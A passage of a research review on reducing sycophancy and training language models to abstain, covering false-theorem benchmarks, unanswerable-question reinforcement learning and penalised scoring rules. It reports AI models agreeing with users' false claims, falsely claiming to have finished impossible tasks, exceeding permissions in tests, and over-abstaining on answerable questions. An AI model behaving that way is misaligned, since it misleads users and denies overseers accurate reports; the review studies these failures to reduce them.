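The closest test of a better prompt mix is *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which studied Google's PaLM models. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions had made all of them more likely to repeat a user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, by an average of 26 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. Annotators didn't compare responses in that training, so biased preference labels can't have caused the increase. Wei and colleagues suggest that the data may not have taught the models to distinguish a user's opinions from the user's instructions.

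Researchers built new prompts from 17 published datasets. In one prompt, a linguistics professor disagreed that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, then asked whether the model agreed. Across the dataset, the user's opinion was unrelated to the truth of the claim, so copying it would not help the model answer correctly. After 1,000 steps of further fine-tuning, the models repeated users' opinions 4.7 to 10 percentage points less often. The larger models also stopped accepting obviously wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when the user endorsed them, although the new prompts contained no mathematics.

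This worked on the sums only after Wei and colleagues removed claims the model could not judge. They asked each model about 100,000 claims without the user's opinion and dropped the ones it got wrong. The 62-billion-parameter model rejected nearly all the false sums with this filter but behaved erratically without it. The 8-billion-parameter model accepted the false sums with or without the filter, perhaps because it had guessed correctly on many of the remaining claims.

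Dropping knowledge-boundary questions helped reduce sycophancy. A model can learn that the right response depends on whether a claim is true only if it can distinguish true claims from false ones. Otherwise, it can't detect a pattern in when to agree with the user and when to disagree, and it may learn to answer at random.

The filter was necessary partly because the model had to choose between "agree" and "disagree". A preference dataset could instead keep the claims the model can't judge and reward it for abstaining. Wei and colleagues did not test this, so their result supports removing such claims only when the training format doesn't let the model abstain.

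### False theorems

Mathematics offers a stricter test because a false statement can look plausible. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 501 problems from that year's competitions, changing one, for example, from proving that a polynomial has a nonreal root to proving that it has none. A response counts as sycophantic if it tries to prove the false statement without identifying the flaw. GPT-5 did this in 28.5% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.1%.

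Lack of ability explains some of this sycophancy, but not all of it. On the harder, proof-style problems, GPT-5 "proved" a false version 20.8% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.2% of the time when it could not. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, where sycophancy was less common if the model's original answer was correct.

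Petrov and colleagues also changed the training prompts, fine-tuning Qwen3 4B on a set in which 90% of the problems were false and the chosen examples exposed the error. Sycophancy fell only from 55.5% to 50.9%, and each figure has a margin of about 4 points, so the drop could be due to chance. Telling the untuned model to check each problem before solving it reduced the rate to 43.7%. The model had written the training responses itself, so training on them could teach it when to object but not mathematics it didn't know.

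### Newer models

The strongest models now rarely claim to have proved a false statement. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, in which models are asked to try to prove claims that recent research papers have refuted. A response earns full marks for saying the claim is false, two-thirds for admitting failure, one-third for proving a different claim without saying so, and nothing for a false proof. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%.

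| Model | August 2026 questions | October 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% |

None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the August questions claimed to prove a false statement. In 77 the model identified the statement as false, and in the other 91 it said it could not prove it, so more than half of its success came from abstaining. The results are not directly comparable with BrokenMath's, because the newer test uses "try to prove" instead of "prove", which makes it easier for a model to report failure, and also lets models run calculations.

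Models differ just as much outside mathematics. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed inappropriately about 0.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 48% of the time. Arena lists detection rates from 2% to 91% on BullshitBench, a set of questions with nonsensical premises, and Claude models hold the top 11 places. Some developers have evidently found ways to reduce sycophancy, but we can't tell from these scores whether they changed the prompts, the labels or something else.

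Some sycophancy also arises after training. Putting a short profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested.

### Prompts or labels?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels by holding the prompts fixed. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning on 30,823 prompts from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Another model scored the responses, and only its instructions differed between runs. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one set of instructions emphasised the value and another favoured its opposite. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

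Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions emphasised a value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite, and it was higher with the emphasis for all 20 values. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results. Labels can therefore change sycophancy even when the prompts stay the same, but in this experiment they changed it by an average of only 3 percentage points.

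No comparable experiment has held the labelling fixed and varied how often users are wrong in preference data. The supervised experiments suggest that the prompt mix mainly affects how widely a model agrees. A model can learn to confirm whatever users say if the users in its training data are always right, and to ignore their opinions if the opinions there are unrelated to the truth. Labels better explain why models tuned on data like HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena still give in to mistaken users, since those datasets already contain thousands of relevant comparisons. Neither the prompt mix nor the labels explain why a model fails to spot a false theorem that is beyond its mathematical ability.

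## Does adding unanswerable questions to training restore abstention?

Models abstain more after reinforcement learning that includes unanswerable questions, and in the main experiment a share of 10% was enough for three of the four models. This training usually lowers accuracy on answerable questions by a few points, although the drop reached 10 points in another experiment. There is less evidence about preference tuning, where nobody seems to have varied the share of unanswerable prompts and measured the result.

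### Rewriting competition problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran the most direct test in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They use "hallucination tax" to mean the abstention a model loses during RLVR. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the 40,307 competition mathematics problems in DeepScaleR to make them unanswerable, and called the result Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM).

The instructions gave o3-mini five ways to change a problem. The model could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or leave out the question itself. In one example, three people share 600 marbles, and the new version asks how many a fourth person has. In another, a girl who had 20 white pebbles in the original has "more than 20" in the new version. If no plausible change would work, o3-mini could leave the problem unchanged.

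Two of the researchers reviewed 300 random samples and judged 87% of o3-mini's rewrites to be correct, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. Their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), because it takes skill to tell whether an olympiad problem has become unanswerable. Faulty rewrites can do harm, because if o3-mini left a problem solvable, training rewards the model for saying "I don't know" and not for giving the right answer.

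They then trained four open models by RLVR, replacing 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of about 40,000 problems with unanswerable versions. The reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a correct answer to an answerable problem} \\ 1 & \text{for "I don't know" on an unanswerable problem} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training without unanswerable problems reduced abstention in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. In the table, the number before each arrow is the result of this standard training, and the number after it is the result when SUM made up 10% of the training data. The first three rows show how often the models abstained on unanswerable questions, and the rest show accuracy on answerable ones.

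| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Unanswerable competition problems (SUM) | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 1% |
| Unanswerable factual questions (SelfAware) | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
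| MATH-500 | 70% → 70% | 72% → 72% | 43% → 40% | 70% → 70% |
| OlympiadBench | 25% → 23% | 25% → 23% | 11% → 9% | 23% → 22% |
| Minerva (undergraduate problems) | 24% → 22% | 23% → 19% | 17% → 19% | 17% → 17% |
| AMC 2023 (a US competition) | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

Each model lost between 2 and 4 points on average across the five answerable tests. The largest drops were on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, so a 10-point drop is four problems. The small Qwen model lost 10 points there but hardly ever abstained on mathematics, so over-abstention probably doesn't explain its loss.

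### How many unanswerable problems it takes

Making 1% of the training problems unanswerable, or about 400 problems, had almost no effect on any model. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 80% of unanswerable questions when they made up 10% of its training problems, and on 95% when they made up 30%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's abstention rate stayed near 15% until the share reached 30%, when the rate jumped to about 90%.

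The small model may have needed a larger share of unanswerable problems because, as with GRPO, training can reinforce only the abstentions that a model produces. Shi and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), with one attempt per problem and about 205,000 attempts in total. If a model outputs "I don't know" once in a thousand attempts at unanswerable problems, it would be rewarded for about 20 abstentions when 10% of the problems are unanswerable and about 61 when 30% are.

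Accuracy on answerable problems fell further as the share of unanswerable questions rose. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average had fallen from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average stayed between 50% and 53% at every share, so the best mix depends on the model.

*Omni-Persona* (2026), a study of personalised multimodal assistants, found a similar trade-off with a 3-billion-parameter model. Correct abstention rose from 0.6% with no unanswerable examples in RLVR to 63% when about half the examples were unanswerable, but the model also abstained more when it should have answered. The study concludes that a fairly small share of unanswerable examples balanced abstaining and answering better than an even split.

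### What the reward taught

Shi and colleagues added an instruction to every prompt, telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Their results therefore show that training can make a model follow this instruction on unanswerable problems, but not that it would abstain without being told. The instruction's effect could be large, since a similar line in Moon's prompts greatly increased abstention without any training.

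Instructions can also make small models abstain on the wrong questions. In *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), small models told to decline when a legal document lacked the answer often declined even when the document contained it. Without that instruction, they almost always answered and no longer reliably declined when the answer was missing.

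The hallucination-tax experiment also used strict scoring. A response counted as abstention only if the final-answer box contained the exact words "I don't know". A model that said the answer depended on an unstated number got no credit, although Kirichenko and colleagues would count that as abstention. Some of the near-zero abstention rates after standard training could therefore omit partial abstentions.

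The factual results are harder to interpret because Shi and colleagues used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens live. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. They argue that the rise from 1% to 94% shows models reasoning about the limits of their knowledge, because the training problems were all mathematical. The mathematics tests show that the models didn't abstain on everything, but none of the tests contained factual questions that the models should have answered.

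The reward itself gives a model little reason to admit ignorance. Let $u$ be the probability, from the model's point of view, that a problem is unanswerable, and $p$ its chance of solving the problem if it is sound. Abstaining earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)p$, so abstaining pays when

$$\frac{u}{1-u} > p$$

When the model assigns zero probability to a problem being faulty ($u = 0$), guessing is never worse than abstaining, however hard the problem is. The reward mainly trains the model to detect faulty problems.

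This changes if the model can't tell faulty problems from sound ones, because $u$ is then simply the share of unanswerable problems in training:

| Unanswerable share | Abstaining pays if the chance of solving a sound problem is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

If half the training problems were unanswerable, a model that couldn't tell them from answerable ones would do best by abstaining on everything. Real models can partly tell them apart, so the effect should be weaker, but it could explain why accuracy fell when the share of unanswerable problems was high. It also means a model can learn to abstain on hard problems without learning anything about missing information.

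Shi and colleagues suspect that preference data with too few abstentions may contribute to the tax. Their experiment can't support this, because abstention fell during RLVR, which used no preference data. Preference tuning could only have affected how often the models abstained before it.

### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

A bare "I don't know" is not much use to the owner of a sick dog, who needs to hear that the dose depends on the dog's weight. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to give this kind of explanation. They first fine-tuned it on about 4,600 examples from AbstentionBench's questions, for which DeepSeek-V3 had written reasoning and responses. They then applied GRPO to SUM problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, with these rewards:

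| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without correctly explaining why | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with a correct explanation | −1 | 1 |

A second small model judged whether each explanation matched a reference, and a correctly formatted response earned another point. Under this scheme, a model that can't work out the answer should abstain only if it estimates a more than 50% chance that the question is unanswerable, even if it can explain the problem correctly. Abstaining on an answerable question loses a point, while a wrong answer carries no penalty.

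The results below come from about 2,900 test questions, most of them drawn from the same parts of AbstentionBench as the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Correct on answerable | Abstained on answerable | Abstained on unanswerable | Abstained and explained why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (starting model) | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Starting model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
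| Trained without unanswerable data | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Abstain-R1 without the −1 penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

This is better evidence than the SelfAware result because it covers both answerable and unanswerable questions. The starting model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. After training, abstention rose by 59 points on unanswerable questions and by less than 2 on answerable ones. The model had learned to distinguish them much better, at least on questions like those in its training.

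Liang and colleagues' method preserves the starting model's accuracy, as they say, but the same training without unanswerable data produced a model 10 points more accurate on answerable questions. The difference comes from over-abstention, because Abstain-R1 declined to answer a fifth of the answerable questions. It was right on 72% of those it attempted, compared with 68% for the model trained without unanswerable data.

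Without the penalty for wrong abstentions, the model abstained on 36% of answerable questions. It also abstained on 82% of unanswerable questions, which would look like the best result if the test included only those questions.

Prompting alone achieved most of the improvement. With five worked examples in the prompt, only one of which was unanswerable, the starting model abstained on 59% of unanswerable questions. It evidently had much of the ability already, and training made it abstain more reliably, with slightly fewer wrong abstentions.

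The gains were smaller on tests that Liang and colleagues had not used for training. On Abstain-QA, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 40%, and on answerable ones from 15% to 17%. On SelfAware it rose from 82% to 91%. A small model can score 82% on SelfAware with no special training, so high scores there are weak evidence that abstention has spread from mathematics to factual questions.

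### Finding out what a model knows

None of these rewards trains a model to abstain on factual questions it can't answer, such as where a minor official was born. Developers need training examples that match the particular model's limits, which they get by asking it questions with known answers and labelling the ones it gets wrong.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each question once. They added "I am sure" to the training example if the model answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it didn't. They kept the correct answer in both cases, so the model was trained to give an answer and then state whether it was sure. A single attempt is a rough test of what the model knows, because random guessing on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time.

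In another version, they asked the model each question ten times and marked the half with the least consistent answers as unsure. This generally worked better and didn't require an answer key. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) used the basic method in its experiments because it was widely adopted.

Meta built a similar check into the training of Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the process had six steps:

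1. Take a passage from the text used in the model's first stage of training.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Have Llama 3 answer the question several times without the passage.
4. Have Llama 3 compare the answers with the passage to see whether they are correct.
5. Have Llama 3 judge whether the answers are informative.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a response that declines to answer.

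This method can produce many knowledge-boundary questions without annotators. It might help explain why Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 8B did better than Tülu 3 on AbstentionBench, although Meta did not publish a comparison with a model trained without these examples.

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a much stricter standard, counting a question as known only if Llama 2 7B answers it correctly ten times out of ten. If the model has a 90% chance of being right on each attempt, it will fail this test about 65% of the time. Meta's process would not label the same question "I don't know", because the model's answers are not consistently wrong. The number of "I don't know" labels in a dataset therefore depends on the threshold, even when the questions stay the same.

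### Preference pairs for "I don't know"

Cheng and colleagues also turned their labels into preference pairs. They fine-tuned the model on half of the questions, then sampled its responses to the other half. They chose the correct answer over "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" over a wrong answer for unknown ones. Ordinary preference data often lacks this contrast between abstaining and answering.

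They tested the results on 11,313 general-knowledge questions, of which the original model knew 45%:

| Method | Answered correctly | Abstained on unknown questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |
| Reward model and PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model abstain on many questions that it had previously answered correctly every time. These made up 19.2% of the whole test, or about 43% of the questions the model knew. DPO recovered many of these answers, probably because its preference pairs also taught the model when not to say "I don't know". The supervised fine-tuning data contained no rejected responses.

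The advantage didn't fully carry over to a different set of questions, Natural Questions, where the total was 66.5% for DPO and 69.9% for supervised fine-tuning. DPO's total was lower because it abstained less on questions the model didn't know, even though it gave more correct answers. Both totals were still higher than the 61.5% from an instruction alone.

These results show that preference tuning can teach abstention if developers build pairs for it, but not how many such pairs an ordinary preference dataset needs. More than half of the test questions were unknown to the model, and the training pairs probably had a similar share, far more than a general dataset would contain. Cheng and colleagues varied the share of "I don't know" labels by changing the threshold, but only with supervised fine-tuning. With more of these labels, the model abstained more often and answered fewer questions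 correctly, although the total of abstentions and correct answers rose.

*TIAR* (2026) includes DPO as a baseline for its reinforcement-learning method. In one set of results, the DPO model's abstention recall ranged from 47% to 100% across six groups of questions, and its precision from 74% to 99%, so training for abstention evidently worked much better on some kinds of question than on others.

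*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a cruder way to prepare small models for reinforcement learning, by replacing a random 30% of the answers in their fine-tuning data with an abstention. This gives reinforcement learning some abstentions to reinforce, but it also teaches the model to abstain on questions it can answer. Both models' accuracy fell substantially on medical and mathematical questions. The study suggests that replacing 10–20% might work better but does not test this.

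### Does the habit carry over?

Researchers disagree about how well abstention carries over to new subjects. Zhang, Diao and colleagues call it a "meta-skill" because models trained on five datasets were also better at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones on a sixth, unfamiliar dataset. Their experiments with a single dataset had less consistent results. On unfamiliar subjects in a set of factual questions, their method raised this ranking score from 64 to 77 for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 78 to 75 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

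Liang and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that gains from supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data are often brittle outside the collected examples. They include training on CoCoNot, the collection that Tülu 3's developers used, in this category. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction tuning does not generalise well across subjects, and that further fine-tuning can weaken it. Tülu 3's uneven results on AbstentionBench fit this view.

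### Why "I don't know" labels expire

An "I don't know" label on a question about an official's birthplace is correct only while the model can't answer correctly, and that can change even during the training that uses the label.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, measured this change in Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned the model only on multiple-choice questions it already answered correctly and confidently, so the training should have added little new knowledge. Among questions where the model had originally given the right option a probability below one half, that probability rose for 69%. Not all of these answers became correct, but some labels would have trained the model to abstain on questions it could now answer.

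Zhu and colleagues also found many nearly identical questions with opposite labels. If a model can correctly answer where one official was born but not where another from the same town was born, the first question is labeled with an answer and the second with "I don't know". A model that can't distinguish the two may learn to abstain on both. To reduce these conflicts, the researchers removed "I don't know" labels from questions on which the model had improved. They also selected the answers in which the model was most certain and the abstentions on questions where it was least certain. These changes reduced over-abstention and improved overall performance.

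Labels made for another model can be much worse. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on labels made for a Mistral model, the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 28.6% to 18.4%. With labels made for a Baichuan model, it fell to 8.9%, and Llama abstained on about four-fifths of the questions it had known. Mismatched knowledge doesn't explain all of this loss, because part of it came from the larger number of "I don't know" labels in the other models' datasets.

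A developer can reuse UltraFeedback's false-premise questions for any model, but would need to recheck every knowledge-boundary pair for each new one. A pair that rewards "I don't know" for one model could teach a stronger model to withhold a correct answer, and a pair made for a stronger model could teach a weaker one to guess. Developers therefore have good reason to leave such pairs out of published datasets and generate them separately for each model.

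### Training on impossible tasks

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled a web browser or made it return errors. In a third group, OpenAI removed something important from the request, such as the image the user was asking about.

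The last group is close to the dog question. OpenAI does not say how many of these tasks it used, but it compared the finished model with its predecessor, o3:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses to coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses to questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
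| Abstention recall on AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

In the first three tests, "deceptive" includes claiming to have finished an impossible task or making up an answer. These tests closely resemble the training tasks, and GPT-5 improved on o3 much more in them than on AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of questions. This would be expected if GPT-5 had learned mostly about the particular situations in its training. But the two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of any change came from the impossible tasks.

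OpenAI's results on SimpleQA suggest that a model can abstain much more often with little loss of accuracy. The smaller GPT-5 reasoning model answered 22% of these hard factual questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, which implies that it abstained on about 52%. Its predecessor, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, so it almost never abstained. The larger model abstained on about 5% of questions, up from almost none for its predecessor, o3. OpenAI does not attribute these changes to the impossible tasks.

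Laboratories still test for this behaviour. OpenAI repeated its deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, and Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to make up missing inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time.

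## Can a different scoring rule do the same without different prompts?

Experiments that add unanswerable questions to training also reward the model for abstaining on them, so they change the scoring as well as the prompts. The scoring may matter more, because if a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, a model loses nothing by guessing, whichever questions it trains on. Penalising wrong answers can teach a model to abstain on factual questions it can't answer, even if nobody writes unanswerable questions for it. There is much less evidence that this works for questions with false premises or missing details.

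### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam on which a blank earns nothing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know" and a request for a missing detail. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews work this way. The exception is WildBench, one of the tests used to evaluate RIP. It has a model rate each response from 1 to 10, but its instructions may lead that model to rate "I don't know" below a fair response that contains made-up facts. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

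Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - L(1-p)$$

from answering, which is more than 0 only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty $L$ | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Expected score from answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
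| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. With a penalty of 3, a model should abstain when its answer has a 60% chance of being right. Artificial Analysis' net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, uses a penalty of 1.

A developer can set the same thresholds by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer scores $c$, a wrong one $w$ and an abstention $a$, and right answers score more than wrong ones, answering pays when

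$$p > \frac{a-w}{c-w}$$

so 0.75 points for "I don't know", with no penalty for errors, also gives a threshold of 75%.

The incorrect guesses begin in the first stage of training, on web text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model must make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the work, adds that including abstentions in that text would not remove most of these errors. Later training could still remove them, but not if developers judge the model by scores that reward guessing.

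### Replies and limits

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the incentive to guess, but don't separate them experimentally. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists their account alongside two others: a proof that no language model can be right about every computable question, and preference tuning. The proof doesn't make false answers unavoidable, because a model can abstain, as OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

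The argument about exam scores applies most directly to RLVR, where the training reward is itself a score. In RLHF, the score comes from a reward model, which can rate abstaining above or below a wrong answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to preference tuning, reasoning that reward models inherit annotators' preference for confident answers. If a reward model gives 2 points to a right answer, 1 to a wrong one and 0.5 to "I don't know", the model should always guess, however unsure it is. If "I don't know" earned 1.5 points instead, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% confident.

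A different scoring rule only works if the reward model scores right answers higher than wrong ones. If it gives both the same score, the chance that the model being trained is right doesn't affect its reward. To maximize reward, that model should then always abstain if abstaining scores higher than answering, and always answer if abstaining scores lower. A developer can't fix such a reward model by adding a bonus for "I don't know".

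Kalai and colleagues also exclude some unanswerable questions from their theory. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a response about mobile phones. Whether that response is an error depends on what the user meant, which the prompt doesn't state, so their definition of an error doesn't cover it.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state their scoring rule in each question. In the 2026 version of their paper, they tested this on four models with SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple check meant to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. When told that only correct answers count, the model picks the better answer instead of abstaining. The table shows results without the check before each arrow and results with it after.

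| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, told that abstaining earns half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 71% → 73% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 50% → 51% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 49% → 51% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 46% → 47% | 14 → 17 |

On an ordinary accuracy test, the check lowers every model's score even though it reduces errors, so a developer who went by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt states the scoring rule, the check helps in every case.

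Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour without training. Without the check, adding the rule to the prompt raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, unlike the small open models in Moon's tests. But they remained overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

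Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. Someone asking what dose to give a sick dog won't add that a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model also has to estimate how harmful a mistake would be.

### Penalising wrong answers during training

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the training prompts fixed and changed only the reward. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on questions from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and gave the model web pages that might contain the answer. Every prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if unsure.

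One version of the reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The model learns nothing from a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, because both get −1. A three-valued reward gives the abstention 0 instead. The mean is then −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer −1. If the group also contains enough correct answers, the mean rises above 0 and training discourages the abstention.

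The thresholds below follow from the formula above, and the abstention rates for the first two rows from the published accuracy and error rates.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
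| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more and made fewer errors each time the reward for abstaining rose. The prompts were the same each time, so they can't explain the difference. Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but their measure of truthfulness, like that reward, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores abstentions. If each abstention counted for half a point, a reward of 0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 against 49.2.

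The training data did include some unanswerable questions. *CRAG* (2024) lists false-premise questions as one of the benchmark's eight types. *Honest AI* (2024) gives the example of one about the rap album Taylor Swift released before she moved to pop. She released no such album, and the expected answer is "invalid question". The prompts instructed the model to answer with exactly those words when a question had a false premise, so a correct objection could earn the full reward under either scheme. The experiment therefore shows that scoring affects abstention when the prompts stay fixed, but not that a penalty can teach a model to spot false premises without examples of them.

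Wei, Yang and colleagues also compared the penalty with labels for questions beyond the model's knowledge. They sampled 256 responses to each question and labeled it unknown if none was correct. Giving a reward of 1 for abstaining on these questions helped when the basic reward had two values, but lowered the truthfulness score from 37.2 to 32.7 when it had three. They suggest the labels went out of date as the model learned.

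DPO with these labels had even less effect. The preference pairs favoured "I don't know" over a wrong answer on unknown questions and a correct answer over a wrong one on the rest. After training, the model abstained on only about 6% of questions, slightly less than before. The strict definition of "unknown" may be partly responsible, because a question qualified only if the model failed all 256 attempts. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly on each attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256, so the pairs would rarely have trained it to abstain on questions it nearly always gets wrong. Cheng and colleagues, who had more success with DPO, counted a question as unknown if the model failed even one of ten attempts.

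A penalty can also make the model abstain too often if the checker is unreliable. When a simple rule-based checker replaced the language model that graded answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. If the checker rejects correct answers because of their wording, the model's apparent chance of success falls below the threshold, and abstaining becomes the best policy.

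*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent such a collapse in models that search the web. It estimates the model's chance of answering each training question correctly and uses this estimate to set the reward for abstaining. It then reduces that reward to discourage the model from abstaining too often. It also uses the estimates to calculate the expected abstention rate for each batch.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

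Instead of choosing one penalty, a developer can train a model to state how likely its answer is to be right, and let the user or another program decide when that is good enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method called RLCR. If $v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$v - (q-v)^2$$

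A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.36 on average if it reports 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%. In general, a model scores best by reporting its true probability $p$ of being right, which gives an average score of $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The exact form of the second term matters. If it were the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would score −0.07 on average. The model could score 0 instead by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

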